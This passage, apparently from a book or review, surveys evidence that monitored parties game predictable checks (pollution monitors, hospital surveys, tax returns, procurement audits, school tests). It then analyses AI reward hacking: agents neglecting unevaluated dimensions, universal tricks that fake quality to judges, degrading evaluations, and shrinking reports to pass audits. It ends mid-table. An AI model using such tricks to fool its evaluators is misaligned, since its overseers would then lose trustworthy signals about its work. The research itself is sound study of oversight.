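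Even the evidence on "frozen" hake depended partly on luck. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak hadn't expected the trick, and the research plan they registered that September doesn't mention it. They could collect systematic data only because the shoppers noticed it early in the month.

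## Observational evidence on where gaming goes

Most inspection schemes are not run as experiments, so they have no comparison group and usually no mystery shopper. To see what happens where nobody checks, researchers need a second record of the same conduct that people had no reason to manipulate. Economists and education researchers have found such records for air monitors, hospitals, tax returns, public purchasing and school exams. The air monitors and hospital inspections left most days unchecked, the tax and purchasing checks left out part of the work, and the exams left out much of the syllabus.

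### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and decides each year which counties meet them. Factories in a county that fails face stricter permits, and the county can lose federal approval for road projects. Many monitors collect dust on filters that staff must handle by hand and send to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a monitoring site cost $21,000 a year if it ran every sixth day and $41,000 if it ran daily. The agency therefore lets hundreds of sites run every sixth day and publishes the dates a year ahead.

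Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to measure air pollution on the five days out of six when monitors were not scheduled to run. The satellite passes over once a day and estimates the amount of dust from how much sunlight the air blocks. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat over the six-day cycle except for a dip on the monitored day.

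Weather and ordinary business don't follow a six-day cycle, so the dip is hard to explain without the monitoring calendar. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to cause a dip. He found none around sites that measured every day, or around some 800 monitors for other pollutants, which mostly kept to the same calendar but carried no penalties. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the dip around them disappeared.

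The 1.6% average understates the gap in months when counties risked exceeding the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, because it includes many months when they didn't. The gap was more than 7% when the previous month's readings had been above the limit, and disappeared when they had been far below it. If a 7% gap lasted all year and showed up equally in the ground readings, a county with a true average of 15.5 would record about 14.4 and pass.

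Zou found that after a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the dates when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days and carrying on as usual the rest of the time, rather than saving up emissions for unmonitored days. In terms of the cost condition, this behaviour passes every check that could occur while requiring restraint on only about 61 days a year.

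The satellite data don't show who cut pollution on monitored days, or how. Factories seldom know last month's readings, but local governments do, and Zou found some direct evidence that they respond to the monitoring schedule. When pollution is high, they issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Across 346 reporting areas, they were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232 in ten years, far too few to explain the whole gap. Counties with large gaps also tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity on average, so they can move work from one day to another more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock. Zou thinks these facts are consistent with coordination between officials and industry.

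Zou doubts that measuring on random days, the obvious remedy, would be practical. The state and local agencies that run the sites need notice to prepare the filters, and their governments suffer if the county fails. A random calendar sent to them in January would be unpredictable to others, but the agencies, which are best placed to exploit it, would know the dates in advance.

Measuring more often might work better. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, perhaps because cutting emissions on twice as many days costs about twice as much. But the EPA tends to measure more often in more polluted areas, so the two groups of sites differ in other ways. Zou also found some response around three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

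Officials who control a pollution monitor can switch it off when they expect bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped working on days when the local government had forecast bad air. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that local officials were suspected of shutting down during a traffic jam in 2013, and found that it took 33% fewer samples on those days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Randomizing the sampling dates wouldn't prevent this unless the EPA treated a missing reading as a bad one.

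### Hospitals in inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them unannounced. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) asked whether patients admitted during an inspection were less likely to die than patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after it. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, according to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, a news summary for clinicians.

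Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, against 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death for every 550 patients. The fall was largest in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated this fall at 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them for about as long, which makes it less likely that they improved their figures by turning sick people away.

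The study's main limitation is that nobody knows what the staff did differently. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, reports that the effect didn't seem related to anything the inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers' best guess was that clinicians are more vigilant when someone is watching. Jena, who is also a physician, called the inspectors' arrival "an enormous fire drill" in the university's press release, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). The release also reports a small fall in complications after surgery and no change in pressure sores or non-fatal cardiac arrests. Arora, an outside commentator, told The Rheumatologist that hospitals might have made a concerted effort to follow safe practices, or something else might have been going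 on. Healthcare Dive reports that year-round vigilance in large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, but hospitals don't know which practices they would need to keep up.

The study found a difference between inspection weeks and the rest of the year, so unpredictable visits did not make staff as careful all year as they were in inspection week. This does not establish that surprise inspections change conduct only while the inspectors are in the building. A hospital that doesn't know the date can't prepare for it, but its staff can react once the inspectors walk in.

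The study can't show whether surprise also improved care in ordinary weeks. If fear of a visit prevented some deaths all year round, it would lower mortality equally before, during and after the inspection, so comparing those weeks would not reveal the effect. Measuring it would require a second group of hospitals that knew their inspection dates in advance or had no inspections. Zou notes a similar limit in his main comparison, which measures the gap in pollution between days and not the overall effect of monitoring, so he also studied the sites that closed.

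An inspector can avoid the reaction by checking work done before the visit, as Olken's engineers did when they dug into finished roads. In a hospital, inspectors could pick a past month at random and examine how staff had treated that month's patients. Staff might tidy up the records, but they couldn't change the care those patients had received.

### Ecuadorian firms that discovered new costs

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority carried out a check on tax years that were already over, so timing made no difference. Firms there pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. Firms that claim back value-added tax must list their purchases from each supplier, and the authority used these lists to estimate each supplier's sales. For many firms, the estimate was higher than the revenue they had reported. The authority sent almost 8,000 emails asking such firms to amend their returns for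 2008, 2009 or 2010.

Most firms did nothing, and between 11% and 19% amended their returns, depending on the year. Some emails went to dead addresses, and the authority could legally prosecute a firm for ignoring the request only if an official had delivered it by hand.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines firms that raised their reported revenue after the tax authority emailed them about a shortfall. When the emails included the authority's estimate of revenue, as they did for 2009 and 2010, these firms added 93 cents of revenue for each dollar of the shortfall, compared with 36 cents for 2008, when the emails gave no figure. Across all three years, they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added.

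The sample email concerns a firm that had reported revenue of $190,500, while the tax authority's estimate was $255,300. If the firm added the missing $64,800 and changed nothing else, it would owe about $13,800 more in tax, since employees receive 15% of profits and the rest is taxed at 25%. If it also raised its reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, it would owe about $550 more. All the emails together raised about $2 million. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the firms that amended their returns would have owed around $23 million if they had accepted the authority's estimates and left their reported costs unchanged.

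The displacement was visible because each firm had filed two versions of the same return. By the time the emails arrived, a firm's purchases and sales were fixed, and it could change only what it reported. Firms usually put the new costs on lines the authority would find hardest to verify, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs". Honest forgetfulness is unlikely to explain the changes. A firm that had overlooked one branch of its business would probably add revenue and costs at close to its usual profit rate, but the profit rate on the added amounts was almost unrelated to the rate on the original return. More than a quarter of the firms that received an email had originally reported no revenue.

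The estimate has no formal control group. It assumes that firms wouldn't have amended their returns without an email, which seems safe because firms that received none almost never did. A bigger problem is that some of the added costs may have been real, and only a full audit could show whether they were. Across all firms, 26% of returns listed lower costs than other parties' records showed, and Carrillo and colleagues suggest that firms understate both revenue and costs to look small. A firm that had to admit to more revenue might then have declared genuine costs that it had left out before. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the increase in costs was probably fake. Either way, checking revenue led firms to report higher costs, and their tax bills barely changed.

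### Chilean buyers who avoided auctions

Displacement can happen without dishonesty. Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an open auction, or through a direct contract with a supplier if they give a reason for not holding an auction. The government had been encouraging auctions because any qualified firm can compete and the losers have an interest in reporting irregularities. The Comptroller, Chile's national audit agency, checked both kinds of purchase against a list of 53 possible checs that dealt mainly with auctions, and between four and seven for direct contracts.

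Suppose each of these checks has a 2% chance of turning up a mistake. An auction that goes through all 53 will produce about one finding on average, and a direct contract that goes through seven will produce 0.14. An official who wants to avoid findings therefore has a reason to avoid auctions. The real difference was smaller, partly because auditors also check how suppliers carry out a contract, and those checks are much the same for both kinds of purchase. At the researchers' request, the Comptroller recorded every check in a special set of audits covering 105 contracts. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as direct contracts and produced twice as many findings.

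To test whether officials responded to this, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, used a secret score that had helped the Comptroller choose whom to audit in 2011 and 2012. Public bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it. The two groups were otherwise similar, and neither knew the score existed. In the year of the audit, the share of the budget spent through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower for bodies just above the cutoff than for those just below it, and the share spent through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher.

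The auditors were examining contracts from earlier years, not these new purchases. The officials appear to have changed their methods because they learned from the audit what auditors look for. More than half of the increase in direct contracts was justified as an "emergency", which is hard to disprove later because a buyer can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. Most of the shift was from auctions with more than three bidders to direct contracts that needed only one quote, and more of the business went to firms that had already sold to the same body.

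Gerardino and colleagues found evidence against some innocent explanations. The audited bodies hadn't switched to products that are harder to auction, and officials said in a later survey that audits disrupted their work very little, so a backlog was unlikely to have caused real emergencies. The survey also helps to explain why a few procedural mistakes mattered so much. Formal penalties were rare, but 73% of officials thought the overall consequences of a finding, including damage to their careers and reputations, were at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

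The effect of a single audit on behaviour is much less certain, because crossing the cutoff raised the chance of being audited by less than a fifth. Scaling up the result would imply that an audited body moved between 38 and 49 percentage points of its spending away from auctions, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The difference between the two groups also fell by about half in the second year. By then, some bodies below the cutoff had faced audits, and others may have heard from colleagues how auditors treat auctions.

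Gerardino and colleagues suggest random checks as one remedy. The auditors could examine a few randomly drawn steps of each auction instead of all of them. If they drew seven of the 53, an auction in the example would produce 0.14 findings on average, the same as a direct contract. Officials would still have some reason to do every step properly, because each would have a 13% chance of being checked. The auditors would miss more mistakes, but they would not scare officials away from auctions. They could also look harder at the reasons given for direct contracts, or audit the bodies that use such contracts most.

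In Chile, auditors checked both options but one more heavily. In Olken's Indonesian villages, where officials' relatives got more of the paid jobs, the auditors didn't examine hiring. The Ecuadorian case is in between, since the authority could have checked costs in person but seldom had the staff.

### Exams that repeat themselves

An exam can be secret every year and still become predictable over several years. American states publish standards, which list the skills pupils should learn in each subject, and test pupils on a sample of them. After the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, schools faced consequences for poor results. *The Roots of Score Inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examines how state tests kept sampling the same narrow part of the curriculum. By reading old papers, teachers can discover which standards in the syllabus examiners never test.

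If a subject has 40 standards and each year's test covers ten drawn at random, the chance of getting the same ten two years in a row is about 1 in 848 million. A teacher who sees the same ten in successive years can safely conclude that the examiners aren't drawing at random. The argument for an unseen exam then no longer applies, because the teacher is in much the same position as if the state had announced the questions' topics, as in Lazear's model. Parents and officials still read the results as a measure of the whole subject.

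Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, compared questions within the same state tests and found that pupils did better on standards that had made up a larger share of the test in earlier years. This suggests that teachers concentrated on those standards. The method needs only the results for each question, not a second exam. But it doesn't show what happened in the classroom, and teachers might have spent more time on these standards anyway if they were the most important ones.

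The result can be *score inflation*, in which marks rise more than pupils' knowledge does. Suppose pupils start out knowing half the material on each of the 40 standards. Their teachers then work hard on the ten that are always tested and neglect the rest a little.

| Share of material that pupils know | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten standards on the state test | 50% | 90% |
| Thirty other standards | 50% | 45% |
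| All forty standards | 50% | 56% |

The average mark on the state test rises by 40 points, although pupils have learned only enough of the subject to justify a 6-point rise. Marks on a second test that sampled all 40 standards would rise by about 6 points, and the 34-point difference would be inflation. Nothing important should depend on the second test, or teachers would study its old papers too.

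In *Measure for Measure*, Jennings and Sohn (2014) compared results from high-stakes and low-stakes tests. According to a summary in The Society Pages, the high-stakes results showed signs of "educational triage", in which schools decide which pupils to help according to what the test rewards. The low-stakes results showed no such signs. Jennings and Sohn relate this triage to where policymakers set the pass mark. A pass mark can stop an agent from neglecting one task in favour of another, but in a school it can also encourage teachers to neglect pupils who are sure to pass or sure to fail.

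A comparison of two tests is fair only if they are meant to measure the same thing. Nonpartisan Education Review, a fierce critic of this line of research, raises this objection to a study that compared the Texas state test with the Stanford test, a commercial exam. Because the Stanford test is proprietary, the study couldn't match the two question by question. It relied instead on an earlier comparison for a different grade and an older Texas test, in which, according to the Review, common standards covered only 61% of the questions. The Review also objects that the study didn't account for differences in how schools ran the two tests.

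If pupils made real progress on material that only the state test covers, their marks would rise on that test alone, and the gain would look like inflation. They might also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Comparing gains instead of levels corrects for low effort if it stays constant, but not for differences in content. A state could avoid both problems by adding unscored questions on neglected standards to its own test, without telling pupils which ones they are.

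To reduce score inflation in the first place, examiners would have to draw questions from the whole syllabus every year. Luck would then matter more, because a paper that tests ten of the syllabus's 40 standards may suit one school better than another. That luck doesn't average out within a school if all its pupils sit the same paper. Examiners could instead write four papers, each testing a different ten standards, and assign them at random within each school. The school's average would then cover all 40 standards, but pupils would be harder to compare with each other.

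### Matching the remedy to the gap

As with restaurant inspections, a remedy for one kind of gap does little for the others. Random dates would help against cities that hold back on days they know will be monitored. But an exam that always covers the same ten standards needs questions on other standards, because neither random dates nor more questions on those ten would test the rest.

Ecuador's tax authority needed its checks to cover more. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments in its position might limit deductions to costs that are easy to verify. The authority could also audit a random sample of the amended returns, so that any reported cost might be checked, but this would require a heavy penalty. If all the added costs in the sample email were false, they would save the firm about $13,200. If one amended return in ten were audited, the total penalty would have to exceed $132,000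 to outweigh that saving, even if auditors always recognised false costs. The authority might find such a penalty hard to collect, since it couldn't get most firms to answer an email.

A new measure that closes one gap in monitoring can open another. The satellite data in Zou's study were useful because no county had anything to gain from low readings. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning. If the EPA began to penalise counties for high satellite readings, a wood plant could keep the readings within the limit by starting its dirtiest work at eleven.

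## What models and simulations predict for strong optimizers

Factory managers, accountants and fish vendors mostly find the gaps in a scheme slowly, through experience and gossip. A *strong optimizer*, an agent or training process that can find high-scoring behaviour its checkers did not foresee, may find them much faster. AI training is the main example, because it adjusts a system over many rounds towards whatever earns reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem to the design of such rewards. A robot that fetches coffee also has to avoid hurting people in the break room, even if its designer thinks of fetching coffee as one task. If only the coffee earns reward, training the robot to fetch it better may make the robot more dangerous.

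### Neglect of whatever the evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent whose work has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. The evaluation covers K of them, and K is smaller than N. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N dimensions, and each dimension has diminishing returns. The designer values a unit of quality on dimension i at wᵢ. The agent behaves as if that unit were worth an *effective weight* of

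- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers dimension i
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here rᵢ is the reward for a unit of measured quality, and λ is the *alignment gap*, a number between 0 and 1. As the gap grows from 0 to 1, the agent shifts from following the designer's values to following the reward. Wang and Huang claim only that an AI system behaves as if it had such weights, not that it contains them.

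The agent provably puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions. The effective weight of an uncovered dimension is 1 − λ times its true value, and the effective weight of a covered dimension is always a higher multiple of its true value. Effort follows relative weights, so it moves towards the covered dimensions, and the work is worth less to the designer than it could be.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective weight to true value a distortion index. A covered dimension with an index above 1 doesn't necessarily get more effort than the designer would want, although they say it does. The budget is fixed, so a dimension with an index of 1.4 can lose effort to one with an index of 6. Among equally valued dimensions with the same returns, the one with the higher index will get more effort.

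Their second result concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds a dimension of quality (did the agent use it properly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did the agent pass the output of one correctly to the other?). If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and a hundred tools create at least 5,050. A developer who builds five tests per tool could cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. But this result counts all dimensions equally, and many of the 5,050 may matter very little.

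Both proofs assume that the agent can't affect the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will spend some of its effort on degrading the evaluation, for example by producing work that is hard to assess. A weak agent gains more from another hour of real work than from confusing the evaluator. But real work has diminishing returns, so at some level of capability the agent may gain more from confusing the evaluator. Beyond that point, a more capable agent might leave the designer worse off.

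Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this. They assume that evaluations become less informative as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable, and they haven't shown in general that the advantage switches only once. Their argument also has a gap they don't mention. In the model behind their proofs, every covered dimension earns the agent some reward, so hiding one would only lose that reward. Degrading the evaluation benefits the agent only if the evaluator gives credit for work it can't assess, and Wang and Huang assume this benefit without deriving it. A designer who gave no marks for unreadable work would remove much of the incentive, just as the EPA could by treating a missing pollution reading as a bad one.

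### Adding a random draw to the model

Wang and Huang consider only a fixed evaluation. The extension to random evaluation that follows is a new derivation from their model, not one of their results. Suppose the evaluator measures one dimension of each piece of work and picks dimension i with probability pᵢ. The agent chooses its effort before the draw, so it expects a reward of pᵢrᵢ for each unit of quality. The effective weight becomes

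λpᵢrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ.

If the evaluator sets the odds and rewards so that pᵢrᵢ is proportional to each dimension's value, say c × wᵢ, the effective weight is (λc + 1 − λ)wᵢ. This multiplies every true value by the same number, so the agent divides its effort exactly as the designer would. A dimension the evaluator never draws still has an effective weight of (1 − λ)wᵢ, and the agent neglects it as before.

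For example, take four dimensions, each with a value of 1, and an agent with a budget of 1 and an alignment gap of 0.8. The reward weight is 4, and quality is the square root of effort, so the agent divides its effort in proportion to the square of each effective weight. If the check always falls on the same dimension, the effective weight is 3.4 for that dimension and 0.2 for each of the others. If the check is equally likely to fall on any of the four, every effective weight is 1.

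| Dimensions in the draw | Effort on each of these | Effort on each of the others | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fixed check) | 99.0% | 0.3% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 49.4% | 0.6% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 33.1% | 0.8% | 1.82 |
| 4 | 25.0% | – | 2.00 |

The evaluator takes one measurement in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from widening the set of dimensions it might measure. A fixed score that weighted all four dimensions equally would have the same effect on this agent, which cares only about its average reward.

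Wang and Huang's result doesn't apply to random draws, because every dimension has some chance of affecting the reward. But the evaluator needs a test for each dimension that might be drawn. For the agent with a hundred tools, the evaluator wouldn't have to run all 5,050 tests each time, but would still have to write them all, unless it could make up a test after the draw, as a human inspector can.

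Oddly, if the designer dropped the evaluation altogether, all four effective weights would be 0.2 and total quality would again be 2.00. The agent in the model always uses its whole budget, so evaluation can only distort how it divides its effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a flat wage rests on similar reasoning.

Suppose instead that the agent can choose how much effort to put in, and each unit reduces its payoff by 1. Without evaluation, it would put in only 0.04 units and produce a total quality of 0.40. If all four dimensions were equally likely to be evaluated, it would put in 1 unit and again produce a total quality of 2.00.

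### Dropping the assumptions

The ideal result depends on the agent choosing its effort before the draw. If it first learns which dimension the evaluator will measure, it faces a fixed check on each task, and total quality falls back to 1.17, although the neglected dimensions change from task to task. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) similarly separates models in which the checker reveals the drawn rule for classifying people before they respond from models in which it doesn't. An AI system that can tell from a task's wording which test will follow has in effect seen the draw, even if the evaluator didn't mean to reveal it. If it can tell half the time, average quality is about 1.59.

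The derivation also assumes that reward rises in proportion to quality. Suppose the evaluator instead gives the full reward of 4 if the drawn dimension reaches a pass mark, and nothing otherwise. With a pass mark of 0.5, the agent can just reach it on all four dimensions, and total quality is still 2.00. With a pass mark of 0.7, the agent can pass on only two. It puts 98% of its effort into those two, and total quality falls to 1.60. A pass mark that is too high can therefore lead the agent to neglect some dimensions again, even though every dimension is equally likely to be drawn.

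Some training methods break this proportionality in a less obvious way. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which a language model writes a group of answers to one problem. A basic test scores all the answers, and a better but more resource-intensive test audits some of those that pass. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

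Li and colleagues prove that if a training method uses only the difference between each reward and the average, random audits affect the expected training step only through the chance of an audit multiplied by the change in reward for a cheat that the audit exposes. An evaluator could therefore audit 28% of the passing answers, scale up the change in reward to match, and get the same training step on average as from auditing them all, though individual steps would be noisier.

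The standard method also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so one very large penalty increases the divisor for every answer. In a group of eight answers, the penalised answer can't score below −2.47 however large the penalty is, while each of the other seven can score up to about +0.35, including any cheats that the audit missed. Li and colleagues calculate the effect for a group of four cheats and four failures. Without an audit, the training step pushes towards cheating with a strength of 0.468, and a full audit pushes against it with the same strength. Random audits with scaled-up corrections should match the full audit, but they leave a push of 0.016 towards cheating.

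Faking is the most damaging exception. Suppose the agent can also spend effort on tricks that raise measured quality, again by the square root of the effort, but don't improve real quality. There might be a separate trick for each dimension, or one trick that works on all four, such as a confident tone that impresses every examiner. Total real quality in the four-dimension example would be as follows.

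| Available tricks | Fixed check on one dimension | Equal odds on all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| A separate trick for each dimension | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| One trick that works on every dimension | 0.85 | 1.06 |

A random draw weakens the separate tricks, because each is useful only a quarter of the time, but it doesn't weaken the universal trick, which works whichever dimension is drawn. The agent spends 72% of its budget on the universal trick, and measured quality on the drawn dimension rises from 0.50 to 1.11 while real quality falls by almost half. Doubling the reward weight would reduce real quality further, to 0.98.

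Even when each rule takes a different trick to game, randomness protects the checker only if using all the tricks takes too much effort. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) study a checker that draws a new classification rule for each person. They argue that this can beat the best fixed rule because some people can't game several rules at once. Their theorem requires that even the best fixed rule makes some mistakes, and that two equally good rules have no best response in common. They suggest this could happen when the rules rely on different features of the same person.

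These conditions aren't enough. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between a rule based on income and a rule based on assets. Acceptance is worth 1, and an unqualified applicant can fake either feature for 0.2. The best responses to the two rules differ, because an applicant who knew the rule would fake only the feature it uses. But under the coin toss, faking both features for 0.4 guarantees acceptance and is better than faking one for an even chance, so the toss doesn't deter any unqualified applicants.

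If each fake takes effort worth 0.6, the coin toss deters gaming. Faking one feature is still worthwhile against a fixed rule, but against the toss the applicant would lose 0.1 on average by faking one and 0.2 by faking both. In this example, the toss stops gaming only when each fake takes effort worth more than 0.5. An optimizer that finds easier fakes can get below that level without predicting the toss.

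### When the optimizer uses up what the proxy omits

In Wang and Huang's model, the agent neglects the uncovered dimensions but never makes them worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider an agent that can take resources away from those dimensions. The designer cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the agent's proxy includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted attribute could fall further, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to slightly increase an attribute in the proxy.

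They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The benefit is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents limits on users' attention and screen space. The best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20.

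Suppose the system starts at 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises the total at first, because both start low. But if the agent keeps optimizing, it ends with about 7.1 on each of these and zero on the other two, and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. A designer who stopped measuring early would see only the improvement.

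In this example the damage is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when it can grow without limit. Roughly, it can if pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or harmful, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result depends on the attributes competing for resources. Wang and Huang point out that effort on one dimension can also improve a related one that the evaluation doesn't cover, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

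If the recommender's designer drew one of the four attributes at random, with equal odds, after the agent had acted, the agent would aim for 5 on each. If one attribute were left out of the draw, the agent would reduce it to zero and reach a total of 17.3. An agent like this has no values of its own that would protect the omitted attribute, so it doesn't make even the small effort that Wang and Huang's agent puts into dimensions outside the draw.

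Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a different remedy, which is to keep changing the proxy as the agent works. In one version, the proxy always contains two attributes, the one where added resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and the agent must leave all other attributes unchanged. In the recommender, the designer would first pair revenue with diversity. The agent would move both to about 5.2, raising the total from 18 to 19.5. Pairing engagement with well-being would then raise it to 19.97, and further updates would bring it to 20.

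Because no update can lower the total, pairs drawn at random would also get there, though usually more slowly, and the designer wouldn't need to know which attribute was most neglected. The random draw helps here even though the agent sees it before acting, but only because the agent can't change the attributes outside the drawn pair. Without that restriction, an agent that fully optimized each pair would reduce the other two attributes to zero, and the total would be 14.1 after every draw.

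Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. They show that frequent updates can also help without this restriction, if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to respond. If the agent might do great damage elsewhere for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest plan in their model is to switch it off immediately.

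### Misreporting to an auditor

These models leave out how false reports are caught. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its own system to a regulator in each of twelve rounds. The regulator audits four randomly chosen rounds, in which it can see the true figure. In the main test, a dishonest company adds five percentage points to the true figure.

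When the company knows the four audit dates, it reports honestly on those dates, lies in the other eight rounds, and is never caught. Burnat and Davidson then keep the dates private and test two simple strategies. The first is to lie in every round, which the first audit exposes. The second is to guess which four rounds the regulator will audit and lie in the rest. The regulator catches both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds.

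This shows that the first company's success depended on knowing the dates, but not that private dates deter lying, because Burnat and Davidson give the company no profits or penalties, and their companies keep lying after the regulator catches them. Both strategies also involve so many lies that the regulator is almost certain to catch at least one. The company that guesses the dates lies in eight rounds and escapes only if its guess is exactly right, a 1 in 495 chance. A company that lied just once would escape two times in three. Under the cost condition, deterring that single lie would take a penalty more than three times what the company gained from it.

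Burnat and Davidson also describe how a company can lie and still pass when it is audited in every round. The regulator allows for chance error, and allows more of it when a report covers fewer people. If the true figure is around 50%, the regulator ignores gaps of up to 3.1 points in a report on 1,000 people and up to 9.8 points in a report on 100. A company that adds five points to the figure in a report on 1,000 people will fail the audit. If it drops 900 of those people from the report, it can add the same five points and pass.

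In simulations of this strategy, the company is never caught, whether it faces one audit, four regular audits or four random ones. The strategy also changes who is harmed. A company that lies about all 1,000 people misstates the figure for people in the report, while one that shrinks the report mostly misstates it for people it left out. The gaming has moved into the evidence the company provides, and more frequent or less predictable audits do not prevent this.

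If the simulated regulator rejects any report on fewer than 500 people, it catches the company at the first audit, but this rule would also reject an honest company with only 300 users. The regulator could also combine the rounds. In the simulation it judges each report separately, although the company errs by five points in the same direction every time. If each of the twelve rounds covered 100 different people, the regulator's usual test, applied to all 1,200, would detect any average gap above about 2.8 points.

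A regulator's willingness to keep auditing may also change. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI solver that answers questions and an AI auditor that decides whether to check the answers, both of which respond to rewards. Suppose the solver gains 1 from giving a misleading answer and loses 5 if the auditor checks it. The solver then has no reason to mislead if the auditor checks more than 20% of answers. Suppose also that the auditor gains 4 for catching a misleading answer, loses 1 for every check and loses another 1 when it challenges an honest answer. The auditor then benefits from checking only if fewer than 60% of answers are honest.

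The two are in balance when the auditor checks 20% of answers and 60% are honest. If the designer doubles the solver's penalty to 10, the auditor checks only 10% of answers at the new balance, and the honest share stays at 60%. This is because the solver at first cheats less under the heavier penalty, so the auditor has less to catch and checks less often. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 4 to 9 would instead bring the honest share to 80%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that training may not settle at this balance, because each system keeps adjusting to the other, and they propose changing the rewards during training.

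## Experiments with AI systems under varied or hidden checks

In the four-dimension model of an AI agent, a random draw weakened separate tricks for each dimension but had no effect on a trick that worked on all of them. Researchers could test this directly by training the same AI system twice, once on fixed checks and once on checks drawn afresh each time, and then scoring both versions on a measure not used in training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with language models in *Rubric Dropout*. The other relevant experiments keep the checks fixed, or hide them without using them as a reward, so they can show which tricks a system finds but not whether random checks would have prevented them.

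### Training on a random part of the rubric

Developers can't mark medical advice against an answer key. Many instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have a second language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward in training is the weighted share of criteria judged to be met. Some criteria are specific to the question, but others, such as "well-organized", appear in many rubrics. A model can meet the "well-organized" criterion every time by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

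Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 training steps, the researchers also gave each model questions from a separate benchmark and had each answer marked by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much to use.

In the random version, each training step left out a new random selection of about 30% or 50% of the criteria in each rubric. All sixteen of the model's answers to a question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so that their scores were comparable.

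The table shows the largest model's average scores on the benchmark questions late in training (steps 400 to 600). The training judge's scores are the stronger judge's scores plus the reported gap between the judges.

| Questions | Criteria ignored | Training judge | Stronger judge | Stronger judge's highest score at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 68.5% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
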